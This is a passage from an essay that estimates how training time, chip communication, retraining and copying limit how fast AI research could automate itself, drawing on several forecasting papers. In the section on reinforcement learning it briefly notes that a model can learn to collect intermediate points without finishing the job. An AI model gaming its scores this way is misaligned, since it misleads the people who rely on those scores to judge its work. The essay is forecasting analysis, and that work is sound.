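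That prediction has not held up well for language models. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, tested it on the open models OLMo 1B and 7B, which have one and seven billion weights. They trained copies of a partly trained model for two billion more tokens, each with a different batch size, and looked for the largest batch size that did not noticeably worsen the error. The noise method underestimated this size by several orders of magnitude.

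They measured the critical batch size directly and found that it was near zero at the start of training, then rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The two models behaved similarly despite their different sizes. A run that started with small batches and enlarged them as the limit rose took 43% fewer steps than the original run and ended with a slightly lower error. A company that isn't yet using this method could shorten its serial training time without reducing quality.

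More training data also allows larger batches, but batch size grows more slowly than the data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a rule from earlier experiments in which the critical batch size grows with the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.47. Ten times the data therefore allows batches about three times as large, which leaves about 3.4 times as many steps. If chips and networks stay the same, the serial part of training gets longer as models grow.

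Better optimizers can move the limit. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA study, compared the standard optimizer, AdamW, with two newer ones, Muon and SOAP. AdamW adjusts each weight separately, whereas Muon and SOAP use the structure of whole tables of weights. With batches of up to 100 million tokens, four times the study's baseline, Muon and SOAP still trained well while AdamW got worse. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) had found a similar advantage for Muon in models of one to four billion weights, where AdamW needed about two billion more tokens to reach the same error.

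In the NVIDIA results, some scores fell as batches grew. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, one model trained with Muon scored 58.2 with 25-million-token batches, 56.8 with 50 million and 55.6 with 75 million. Most of the models were also mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. If a model uses 8 of 256 experts for each token, each expert processes on average only a thirty-second of the batch, so most of the weights are trained on much smaller batches than the full size suggests. The largest workable batch might be smaller for a model without experts.

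The 200,000 steps in the example above can be checked against these measurements. A common rule of thumb for a model without experts is to train on 20 tokens per weight. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations would then train a model with about 2 trillion weights on about 41 trillion tokens. Finishing in 200,000 steps would require batches of about 200 million tokens, twice the largest size that Khona and colleagues tested. The run would need about 410,000 steps with 100-million-token batches, and about 1.6 million with 25-million-token batches.

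A shortage of new text could make training take much longer. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) studied models trained many times on the same text because new text was limited. With a billion tokens of text to repeat, a model with 1.5 billion weights did best with batches of only 262,000 tokens. Larger batches made it more prone to memorize the text, since the noise in small batches seems to protect against that. Smaller batches require more steps, which lengthens training. Min extrapolated that a model with 70 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens of unique text, could need more than 20 years to get close to its best result.

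No company would wait 20 years, and the extrapolation starts from models that are tiny by current standards. A developer with a deadline would use larger batches and accept a somewhat worse model. Min also found that changes such as packing documents together differently on every pass let the two smallest models use batches twice as large. Still, the study found that spending more on chips can speed up training less than usual. For a given deadline, a smaller batch on fewer chips sometimes produced a better model than a larger batch on more chips.

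### Communication between chips

Extra chips also have to exchange data, and this takes a growing share of the time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled the four ways of dividing a run among chips:

- In data parallelism, chips take different parts of the batch and combine their gradients before each update.
- In pipeline parallelism, they take different layers and pass results along. Chips late in the line sit idle until the first results reach them, unless engineers cut the batch into small pieces and schedule them carefully.
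- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer and have to exchange results after every one or two multiplications.
- In expert parallelism, they hold different experts, and each token travels to the chips that hold the experts it needs.

Large runs combine these methods. The Falcon-180B run split the batch 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the arithmetic within layers 8 ways, so it used 4,096 chips.

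One problem is bandwidth, the amount of data that can move each second. As a company adds chips, each chip's share of the arithmetic shrinks faster than the amount of data it has to exchange, so it spends more of its time waiting. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give a typical case in which utilization, the share of the chips' computing capacity that does useful work, is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of chips. Eight times as many chips would then do only four times as much useful work.

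The other problem is latency, the delay before even a tiny message arrives or a tiny calculation finishes. When latency is what holds up a run, more chips do nothing at all. Epoch AI estimates the shortest possible step as

4 × number of layers × delay per multiplication

The factor of 4 comes from two multiplications per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. With 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, more than a thousand times shorter than the 5 seconds in the earlier example. If latency were the only limit, 200,000 steps would take 14 minutes. The 5 seconds is therefore a guess about practical engineering, and better networks or a better division of the work could reduce it.

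Erdil and Schneider-Joseph applied both limits to runs of three months. On NVIDIA's H100 chips, utilization began to fall seriously at about 2 × 10^28 operations, and latency made runs above about 2 × 10^31 impossible. The first limit is 40 times the size of the illustrative run. Both limits are rough, because small changes in the assumed delays or batch sizes change them a lot. When Epoch AI used the rule that ties batch size to the amount of training data, the first limit rose to about 3 × 10^30. Models with fewer, wider layers would also help, though researchers know little about how much this would reduce quality.

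### How long companies choose to train

Communication limits prevent very large runs from being arbitrarily short, but they don't explain why current runs last for months. Companies have been making their runs longer, which suggests they are not training as fast as the technology allows. In an analysis of 38 large language models released since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 per year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). A longer run lets a company train a larger model without buying more chips.

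There is a point at which a longer run stops making sense. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argued that if a run goes on for too long, a competitor who starts later with better chips and algorithms will overtake it. Suppose a company has a release date and is deciding when to start. Starting early gives it more days of computing, and starting late gives it better technology for all of those days. If technology improves exponentially at a rate g, a run of length T produces a result proportional to

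T × exp(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g.

The longest sensible training run depends on which improvements are counted. *The longest training run* estimates 3.55 years if only hardware improves, 14 to 15 months (its headline figure) if algorithms improve too, and 2.52 months if spending also grows. Using newer data, Epoch AI estimated that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.35. The combined factor of about 4 a year gives a longest sensible run of 8.6 months (6.1 to 14.2). On the current trend, runs would reach that length around May 2027 (August 2025 to September 2029).

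Companies may not decide this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compared the theory with past runs and found that their lengths fit all of the upper limits except the shortest. However, it found that the data did not support the theory's account of how researchers choose a length. In a comment on the post, a member of Epoch defended the argument as an upper limit but agreed that other considerations matter too.

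If AI sped up research so that algorithms improved 100-fold a year instead of threefold, while hardware progress stayed the same, the longest sensible run under this formula would fall from 8.6 months to about ten weeks. A company whose AI was rapidly improving itself would therefore have a reason to choose shorter runs, but this calculation alone wouldn't justify runs of a few days.

### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

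Pretraining uses text that already exists, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to produce its own attempts. This takes more serial work, even when the attempts are only text. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives the example of a 96-layer model, which can process 32,768 tokens of existing text in 96 serial steps, one per layer, because all the tokens go through a layer at once. To write the same number of tokens, the model needs 3,145,728 steps, because it has to finish each token before it starts the next.

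Training takes much longer when the tasks are long. Suppose a company wants to train a model on programming or research jobs that each take the model 8 hours, and that the model needs 1,000 updates. If every update has to wait for a new set of attempts, training takes 8,000 hours, or about 333 days. Running 100,000 attempts at once would not shorten the wait for each update, because each attempt still takes 8 hours.

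Running many attempts does help somewhat. McCandlish and colleagues expected tasks with long time horizons or rare rewards to have noisier gradients, so that increasing the batch size would keep helping up to a larger size. Larger batches could reduce the number of updates below 1,000, but fewer updates would still require more examples in total, and there is still a minimum number of updates.

Developers can also make a model learn more from each batch. *Skip What You Can Predict* (2026) tested a method called PrePO, which partly predicts where several successive updates would lead, on three models using four H100 chips. PrePO needed 3.2 to 4.9 times fewer batches of attempts than a standard method to reach the same score. Training was only 2.1 to 3.4 times faster, because the extra calculations made each step about 1.5 times as long. With 8-hour attempts, those calculations would add a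 negligible amount of time to each step. If the saving in batches carried over, which nobody has shown for such long tasks, the 333 days would fall to between 68 and 104.

Asynchronous training shortens the wait further. The company starts attempts at staggered times and updates the weights whenever enough of them have finished. With one update an hour, 1,000 updates take about 42 days. The drawback is that every finished attempt began eight updates earlier, so it includes some mistakes the current model no longer makes and contains no information about mistakes the model has started making since.

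The software can compensate by giving more weight to choices that the current model would also have been likely to make. This becomes unreliable when the current model has drifted too far from the older version that made the attempts, and in an 8-hour task small differences multiply over thousands of choices. Developers may have to discard old attempts or make each update smaller, which then requires more updates. Even with asynchronous training, a new 8-hour strategy takes at least 8 hours to test. If each strategy builds on the results of the last, at most 21 rounds fit in a week.

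Another option is to train on shorter tasks. With one-hour tasks, even 1,000 updates that each wait for new attempts take only 42 days. A company can cut a long job into pieces, start attempts from saved points in the middle, or score intermediate results. But the model may get good at the pieces and not at the whole job. For example, a badly designed database may cause no trouble in the first hour but ruin the project in the seventh, and a one-hour training task would never penalize it. Intermediate scores also have to measure real progress, or the model will learn to collect points without finishing the job.

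Faster inference shortens only the time the model spends generating text. If generation takes all 8 hours of a task, making it four times faster cuts the 333 days to 83. If 2 of the 8 hours go to compiling programs, running tests and waiting for experiments, a fourfold speedup of the other 6 leaves 3.5 hours a task, or 146 days. Higher speed can also mean fewer attempts on each chip, which makes each attempt more expensive. A smaller model would also be faster, but it might fail at tasks that the larger one could learn.

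These methods can be combined. With hourly updates on 8-hour tasks and a quarter as many updates, training would take between 10 and 11 days. This estimate holds only if the two savings multiply, and they might not, because a method that gets more out of each batch may depend on the batch being recent.

### Which part of the time is a choice

At today's scale, most of the time that pretraining takes appears to be a budget choice. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, the largest run that chips can complete efficiently grows with the square of the time allowed. They put the limit for three months at 2 × 10^28 operations, so a run of 5 × 10^26 could take as little as two weeks without a serious loss of utilization, but it would need about a million chips instead of 200,000. That estimate assumes batches of around 4 million tokens. With 25-million-token batches, the same formula gives a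 little over two days on more than six million chips.

Real runs would be slower, because the model leaves out chip failures and communication delays. The company would also have to own the chips or take them from other work, and new ones take a long time to build and install. For an ordinary company, two weeks may therefore be as unrealistic as two days. But the obstacle would be the number of chips, and pretraining doesn't have to take months just because its steps happen in order.

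The serial part of pretraining could shrink further, since AI systems can search for better optimizers and faster implementations. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated research, scores training time and the number of updates as separate goals and requires the trained model to reach a fixed quality. Its models have at most about 50 million weights, so any improvement found there would still have to work on models tens of thousands of times larger.

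Reinforcement learning on long tasks is harder to shorten, because more chips allow more attempts but do not make each attempt finish sooner. The methods that do shorten the wait each risk teaching the model a slightly different skill from the intended one. How much this matters depends on whether the model needs hundreds of rounds of practice on day-long projects to become a better AI researcher, or can learn most of what it needs from tasks that take minutes.

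## How much retraining would delay self-improvement

With a better training algorithm, a company can train for as long as before and get a more capable model, or get an equally capable model sooner. If AI researchers keep finding such algorithms, the company can shorten its training runs while still improving its models.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) lists months-long training and limited computing for experiments as the two major obstacles to an intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms alone. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls a rough research note, Tom Davidson then used two methods to estimate the delay from training, and they gave very different answers.

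### Six doublings instead of five

Davidson measures progress in doublings of software, where one doubling is roughly an improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. He estimates that once AI does all the research, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though it could be as few as two times or more than ten.

If new models also need training, the pace doubles only when research and training both take half as long. Five doublings of software halve the research time. The company uses a sixth doubling to halve the training time, by training an equally capable model with half the computing. The pace then doubles every six doublings of software instead of every five.

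A short calculation shows what this does to the timing. Let S be the level of software, starting at 1, let g be its initial growth rate, and let N be the number of doublings it takes to double the pace. Then

dS/dt = g × S^(1 + 1/N)

and the solution is

S = (1 − gt/N)^(−N)

which becomes infinite at t = N/g. Raising N from 5 to 6 makes the whole process take 20% longer, which is Davidson's figure. Raising it from 1 to 2 makes the process take twice as long, so retraining does most to slow the explosions that would have been fastest. It never stops the acceleration in this model, because adding one to N only makes the acceleration more gradual.

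Halving the computing in a training run halves its length only if the serial part of the run shrinks as well. Davidson acknowledges that retraining could cause a much longer delay if it doesn't. Even if the serial part does shrink, runs get shorter slowly. Cutting a 90-day run to one day takes about 6.5 halvings, and each halving comes with six doublings of software, so software would have to double about 39 times. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up by Davidson and Houlden (2025), assumes that 24 to 64 doublings remain before software reaches its limits. If training runs shrink only in this way, one-day runs come late in an explosion, when AI is already far above human level, so they can't be what starts it.

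### Starting from a 100-day run

Davidson's other method is a spreadsheet that models a company that has just trained an AI able to do all of the company's AI research. The training took 100 days and 10^29 operations, 200 times as many as the illustrative run in the previous section. The company then divides the same chips equally between research on better algorithms and further training. Davidson assumes that the AI's productivity rises in proportion to its total training, and that each operation counts for more when the algorithm is better.

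Little happens at first. In 60 days, half of the chips can do only 30% as many operations as the original run. By then better algorithms make each operation count for four times as much as at the start, so the total rises by about 60%. It reaches 2.5 times the original after 100 days and 13 times after 200. (Davidson's text gives a hundredfold rise after 200 days, but his table gives 13.)

For comparison, he also modelled an explosion in which every better algorithm takes effect immediately and all the chips do research. The results, in months until completion, are:

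| N | Initial doubling time | No retraining | 100-day initial run | 30-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 months | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.2 months | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.1 months | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 0.5 months | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

(Davidson labels N differently above his 30-day results, but the times fit only the definition used here.)

Retraining makes the explosion take a little over three times as long if the initial training run lasts 100 days, and two to two and a half times as long if it lasts 30 days. Not all of this delay comes from waiting for training, because the version without retraining also has twice as many chips for research, which could account for a twofold difference by itself.

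"Completion" means the point where the equations make the AI's abilities infinite, though Davidson notes that real AI would reach some other limit first. According to the formula above, if N is 3 and there is no retraining, software is 8 times better halfway to completion, after two and a half months, and 1,000 times better about two weeks before completion. An AI could therefore become dramatically more capable well before the times in the table.

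Even the fastest case without retraining takes 1.3 months, or about 40 days, so the growth equation and the starting speed alone rule out completion within a week or two.

The spreadsheet's assumptions are also more generous than the note's title suggests. The company never throws away old weights, because all new training adds to what the model already has. Starting again would be slower. If the company began a fresh run on day 60, with half its chips and that day's algorithms, the new model would need 50 days to catch up with the original AI. On day 110 it would be no better than the AI that started the process, while the continuously trained model would have passed 2.5 times the original training on day 100. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil built a version in which every new model starts from scratch, but he doesn't give its results.

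### Why the two methods disagree

The two methods use different training times for the day AI takes over the research. In the five-or-six-doublings calculation, runs have been getting shorter as progress sped up, so they are already short by the time progress is ten times faster than today. In the spreadsheet, a run still takes 100 days when progress becomes ten times faster. Davidson concludes that the spreadsheet is the better guide if automation arrives suddenly, and the calculation is better if it arrives gradually.

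The evidence so far is mixed. METR found that Anthropic's models improved almost twice as fast over the past year, mostly because of AI, which suggests that automation is arriving gradually. But the gradual case also requires companies to shorten their training runs as they speed up, and Epoch AI found that runs had been getting longer.

That would probably change. In Davidson's spreadsheet, algorithms initially become twice as good about every month, which would make the longest sensible run about 44 days under the previous section's rule. The 30-day column is therefore the more realistic of the two, unless automation arrives unexpectedly while a company is in the middle of a long run.

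### The growth equation and the starting speed

Both methods rely on a semi-endogenous growth model, which economists use to study innovation. More research effort brings faster progress, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. What matters most is r, the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. In Davidson and Houlden's version, each doubling of software takes

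2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where p measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Their estimate of r starts from data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They double this to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining. Then they lower it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger machines to design algorithms for, and to 1.2 because improvements get harder to find as software nears its limits. Several of these adjustments are largely guesswork, and the final range is 0.4 to 3.6. *The software intelligence explosion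 debate needs experiments* argues more broadly that the empirical work behind such estimates has used flawed data and models.

With their central values, r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, each doubling takes only 3% less time than the last, and the pace doubles after N = 20 doublings rather than five. Retraining would raise N only to 21. But retraining matters little here because the acceleration is already weak, so its small effect doesn't support the case for an explosion within days.

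Davidson and Houlden also tested retraining in their simulations by replacing N with N + 1. The chance of fitting at least ten years of AI progress into one year was 17% without retraining and 19% with it. Retraining can raise the chance slightly because, in runs where progress is slowing, companies can let training take longer, so progress slows less. The small difference might also be due to chance.

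These results support the fast view less than they seem to. Davidson and Houlden assume that training time is already included in their estimate of how fast progress will be when AI takes over the research. They put that initial speed at 2 to 32 times the recent pace, with a median of 8. One of the calculations behind the range replaces each human researcher with 30 AIs that each think 30 times as fast. The extra copies speed up progress by a factor of 2.8 and the faster thinking by a factor of 5.5, for a total of about 15, but the formula has no term for the length of a training run.

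At eight times the recent pace of progress, software efficiency would double every 11 days. If a 100-day training run used only the algorithms available on its first day, they would be about nine doublings out of date by the end.

Even the fast end of their forecast is well short of a transformation within days. They give about a 10% chance that ten years of progress, measured at the recent pace, happen in four months or less. Ten years in four months would be about seven months of progress each week.

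### Improvements that need no new run

Davidson warns that his estimates leave out two kinds of improvement that could allow a very fast intelligence explosion without retraining from scratch: more efficient inference, and post-training enhancements such as fine-tuning, better prompts and better tools.

Davidson and Houlden raised r from 2.8 to 4 to include post-training enhancements, which implies that these enhancements account for roughly 30% of software progress at that stage of the calculation. If they kept that share while progress ran at eight times the recent pace, they alone would double software in about 38 days. Two weeks of these enhancements would then be as useful as having 30% more copies of the AI. At 32 times the recent pace, two weeks of them would be as useful as having nearly three times as many copies.

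The same numbers can be used to estimate whether quick improvements could sustain themselves without new models. Before the downward adjustments, post-training enhancements contribute 1.2 to r, just above the threshold of 1. If the adjustments apply to them in full, they contribute only 0.36, and improvement that relied on them alone would fade. The true value could lie in between, because Davidson and Houlden think a shortage of chips for experiments matters less for post-training work. But they also suspect that the gains shrink quickly when the underlying model stays the same. These figures rest on a guess about how much post-training has contributed, but they are the best available estimate of whether the harness loop described earlier would grow or die out.

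Further training of existing weights can be slow or fast, depending on its aim. If a company used all its chips to continue a 100-day pretraining run, two weeks would add only 14% to the training unless the algorithm had improved. Training on a particular skill can bring a large gain much sooner if the practice tasks are short and easy to score.

Some better algorithms only help a model that is trained from scratch. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) describes a method from Lee and colleagues that trains a network on artificial moving patterns before it sees any language. The network has to work out the hidden rule behind each pattern. About 160 million tokens of this made later training on text up to 1.6 times faster, and most of the benefit vanished when the researchers reset the layers that relate different parts of the input to one another. The essay describes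 this method as preparation for learning language, so a company whose model has already learned language would have to start a new training run to get the full benefit. A new arrangement of layers may also require a new run, because the old weights may not fit it.

Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. It requires another training run, though usually one that takes much less compute. The smaller model is normally no better than its teacher but takes less compute to run. Distillation can also improve a model if the teacher spends a long time on each problem and the student learns to give the resulting answers immediately. The student then spends a long time on harder problems and becomes the next teacher. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, improved in much this way, by training its network to predict the moves selected by its own slower search. The difficulty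 in applying this method to AI research is knowing which of the slow answers were right.

The gain from cheaper inference is the easiest to calculate. In Davidson and Houlden's model, making inference ten times cheaper doubles the pace of research if the company uses the saving to run more copies, and about triples it if the company can instead make each copy think ten times faster. Engineers could install such an improvement in a day, but these gains are limited. Quantization, a common technique, stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 1 shrinks the weights 16-fold, and shrinking them further would require removing some. A company that already uses 4 bits can shrink them at most another fourfold.

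### Continual learning

A system with continual learning would keep what it learned while working, by updating its weights or in some equivalent way. That would remove much of the delay between finding an improvement and using it, because the AI researcher and its successor would be the same system. Of all the ways around retraining, this one would most weaken the argument that an AI could not improve itself within days.

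Current models have a temporary version of this ability. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that a model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly straight after reading its documentation. But the model holds that knowledge only in its working context, so it is lost when the session ends.

According to the essay, lasting learning in complicated domains will probably require two further advances: a way to compress the contents of the context into the weights, and a model of the world that the AI can use to imagine the results of its actions, so that it gets more practice out of each real experience. Both would take a lot of extra computing for every experience. With a fixed number of chips, a company would have to run fewer copies of the AI so that each could learn more.

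The potential gain is large because copies could pool what they learn. A company that replaced each of its 1,000 researchers with 30 AIs working at 30 times human speed would accumulate about 34,500 years of working time in two weeks. Much of that work would be repetitive, and nobody knows how well the lessons of 30,000 copies could be merged into one set of weights. *The data black hole at the center of AI* also doubts that models have become much better at learning from limited data, and attributes most recent progress to more and better data and the computing used to produce it. If that is right, a continual learner built with present methods might gain much less from those years than a person would.

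Within two weeks, continual learning could do anything from improving the model's memory of the company's own code to making it a much stronger researcher. The low end seems more likely for a first version, because engineers would still be finding out what the method broke in the weeks after full automation. A model that updates its weights all day can forget old skills or learn bad habits, so the company would want to test it repeatedly.

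### Byrnes's case for a different kind of AI

Everything so far concerns AI that learns roughly as language models do. Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that the dangerous kind of AI will work differently. He thinks human intelligence has a fairly simple learning method at its core, which language models lack and researchers will eventually find. His evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units, starts out knowing very little, and is built from instructions that fit in a small genome. People went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with no change to this design.

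He draws three conclusions that would remove most of the delays in this section:

- Training such an AI from scratch would take about a thousandth of the computing that developers used for language models in 2022, perhaps a single gaming graphics card's worth of hardware.
- Going from a system that hardly anyone considers relevant to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. Byrnes contrasts this with the millions of person-years in the scenario *AI 2027*.
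- A run from random weights to the level of an adult human would take "maybe a couple weeks".

He expects the whole transition to take between zero and two years. His argument doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, which he thinks would only shorten an already short period. He believes that by the time an AI is good enough at AI research to improve itself, it is already good at nearly everything else.

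Two weeks looks plausible if the algorithm exists. A thousandth of GPT-4's training is about 2 × 10^22 operations, which 40 H100 chips running at 40% utilization could do in two weeks. Davidson and Houlden put a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 operations, fifty times more. Even that would need only about 2,000 H100s for two weeks, a small cluster for a leading AI company. It is harder to judge how quickly the AI could get through learning steps that must happen in order. Byrnes assumes that it would learn at least 100 times as fast as a person, but at 100 times, 20 years of growing up would still take about ten weeks, and finishing in two would require a speedup of about 500.

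*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* disputes the claim about computing. People seem to learn quickly from little data partly because they already know so much that applies to each new task. In one experiment it cites, people finished a simple video game in under 2 minutes, but needed more than 20 when researchers disguised the objects in it. The essay adds that the brain has around 150 trillion connections, and that larger networks generally need less data. It concludes that most ways of learning from less data use more computing, and that training a human-level AI would probably take at least 1,000 times the computing of the best consumer graphics card.

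In the comments, Byrnes replied that his estimate rests mainly on how much computing he thinks the brain does, rather than on how little data it needs. He pointed out that people born deaf and blind, who miss nearly all the usual sensory data, are about as intelligent as anyone else. The dispute affects who could build such an AI more than how quickly it could be trained. A thousand graphics cards is too many for a basement, but a large company has far more. Even if Byrnes's estimate is 1,000 times too low, a company might still train such a system within weeks.

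A more damaging objection to the fast view appears in a reply to Byrnes's post. The commenter argues that before anyone has the complete algorithm, someone will have a worse version of it. Companies with huge clusters would make that version useful by giving it far more computing power, probably combining it with language models. The commenter expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter adds that even a simple idea can take a long time to work well, since the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet getting from there to current models took years.

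Byrnes answered that the parts of the brain's algorithm might do nothing impressive until nearly all of them are in place, so weaker versions would attract little attention. Another commenter replied that evolution works by small steps that each have to be useful, so the parts should be useful separately. That is a good reason to expect some warning, but one late step could still provide most of the benefit.

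Byrnes's case also depends on language models not being the first to reach human level. He expected them to remain research aids, like search engines and programming tools, rather than become autonomous researchers. Anthropic reportedly already uses Claude as much more than an ordinary tool, though people still supervise it. Byrnes thought the new kind of AI was probably 5 to 25 years away. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives a 25% chance of an advance as important as language models or deep learning within three to five years, based on the rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they already have. The rule doesn't account for what researchers are working on, so the estimate is little more than a reason not to dismiss the possibility.

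If such an AI did arrive, a development cycle that started from fresh weights would still take around two weeks by Byrnes's estimate. That is far shorter than today's cycles but too long to produce a series of new generations within a week. However, Byrnes doesn't rule out a single training run that passes human level and reaches superintelligence within the same week, in which case the length of a cycle would hardly matter.

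In a small precedent from Go, one training run took AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to above the best in roughly 25 hours, according to the commenter who raised the objection about weaker versions. The commenter warned that progress within one run can look misleadingly fast, because Go programs took many years to cross the human range, counting earlier systems. AlphaGo Zero also had a perfect simulator of its task and learned the result of every game as soon as it ended.

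## Copying software is quick, adding hardware is slow

When a training run ends, the company can copy the model's weights within minutes. If the weights fill 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, a link that carries 100 gigabits a second can send them to another machine in 80 seconds. Each machine that receives the weights can send them on, so the number of copies can double with every round of transfers. After ten rounds, which take a little over 13 minutes, 1,024 machines have the model.

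Every copy of an AI has all the training of the original, whereas a second human expert needs another twenty-odd years of education. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson expect that soon after an AI can first do all AI research, a company could run orders of magnitude more such AIs than there are leading human AI researchers today.

Copies may also waste less effort than people do. Economists call it "stepping on toes" when two teams run the same experiment or one team sits idle until another finishes. Eth and Davidson expect less of this among AIs, because they can share databases in a way that people can't share memories. The waste would still matter a lot. Davidson and Houlden use an estimate of parallel work in which 1,000 times as many researchers of the same quality and speed would make progress only about eight times as fast.

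### What each copy needs

A copy of the model can do research only when its weights are loaded into the memory of the chips that run it. An NVIDIA H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 1-terabyte model needs at least 13 chips. Servers usually hold eight, and the company would probably use two full servers, with 1,280 gigabytes in all. That leaves 280 gigabytes for the working memory of the tasks in progress. If each task needs 5 gigabytes, the two servers can run 56 tasks at once from a single set of weights, and each task amounts to a separate researcher.

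With these illustrative figures, a million AI researchers would need about 286,000 chips. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so the researchers would also need about 400 megawatts of electricity, as much as a medium-sized power station supplies. A company that already has enough chips can start all the researchers in an afternoon if it is willing to stop the chips' current work, but otherwise it has to wait for more hardware.

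A thousand copies also share the same weaknesses. If the original can't tell a promising research idea from a dull one, the others can't either, and a bug that one copy overlooks is likely to get past the rest. A model's output is partly random, so the copies don't all make the same attempt, and a company can give them different instructions and reading material. This variation helps with a problem that the model solves one time in fifty, but not with one that requires a skill no copy has.

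What the copies learn afterwards is harder to share than what they started with. If one finds that a certain optimizer fails on large models, it can write a note that the others read within seconds. But a skill gained through further training is stored in the copy's weights. The company could replace the other copies with the improved one, at 80 seconds a transfer, but it would lose whatever they had learned separately. Averaging the weights of two copies sometimes preserves both sets of skills if training has moved them only a little from their common starting point, but can ruin both if it has moved them far apart. A safer method is to collect the records of every copy's work and train one model on all of them, but this brings back the delays of training.

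### Sharing out a fixed number of chips

A company has to divide its chips among running AI researchers, carrying out their experiments, training the next model and serving customers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the number of AI researchers as

AI researchers = algorithm quality × compute for inference / initial cost of one researcher

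If a better algorithm halves the computing needed to run the AI, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it doing research. Software progress can therefore add research labour without new hardware. Increasing the number of experiments this way is harder, as the dispute below shows.

AI companies now use most of their development computing for experiments and other exploratory work. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about $5 billion worth of such computing in 2024, and that only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, basic research, synthetic data (training material that models produce) and similar work. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of open models.

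Forecasters have expected experiments to need a lot of compute even after AI automates research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanied a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, projects that the leading company will use 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers, 35% for their experiments and 20% to generate synthetic data. Suppose a company has 200,000 chips and uses 20,000 of them for AI researchers and 70,000 for experiments. It could double the number of researchers tomorrow by taking another 20,000 chips from the experiments, but then twice as many researchers would share 29% less compute for experiments.

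### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Extra researchers can partly make up for a lack of experiments. They can choose ideas more carefully, find bugs before a run starts, stop a run as soon as the result is clear and learn more from each result. But they still have to test their ideas on real models, which takes chips.

Economists measure this kind of trade-off with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers. If companies then use 2% more chips per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 0.5% more, it is 0.5. A high elasticity means companies can easily replace one input with the other, and an elasticity of zero means they need the two in fixed proportions.

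The standard formula for research output, with equal weights on the two inputs and an elasticity of e, is

output = (0.5 × compute^q + 0.5 × labour^q)^(1/q), where q = 1 − 1/e

One unit of compute and one unit of labour give one unit of output. If labour rises to 1,000 while compute stays at 1, the new output depends on e. When e is 0.5, q is −1 and the bracket is 0.5 + 0.0005. Raising that to the power −1 gives an output of about 2. When e is 2, q is 0.5 and the bracket is 0.5 plus half the square root of 1,000, or about 16.3. Squaring that gives an output of about 266. When e is exactly 1, the formula reduces to the square root of compute times labour, which gives an output of about 32.

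| Elasticity | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | no limit |

When the elasticity is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits output no matter how many researchers there are. The limit rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1, but 1,000 times the labour doesn't bring output close to the higher limits.

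The ceiling also depends on the weights. Equal weights describe a company that would gain as much from 1% more labour as from 1% more compute. A company with plenty of chips and few researchers would gain more from automation. If compute had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise from 2 to 10.

The elasticity also affects whether progress on fixed hardware can keep accelerating. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the elasticity is below 1, research output eventually stops rising, so progress can accelerate without limit only if each proportional improvement makes the next one easier to find. In that case, a fixed team of humans could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, progress can keep accelerating if software doubles more than once for each doubling of research effort. If it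 is exactly 1, and labour and hardware have equal weights, software has to double more than twice, because doubling the labour raises research output by only half a doubling.

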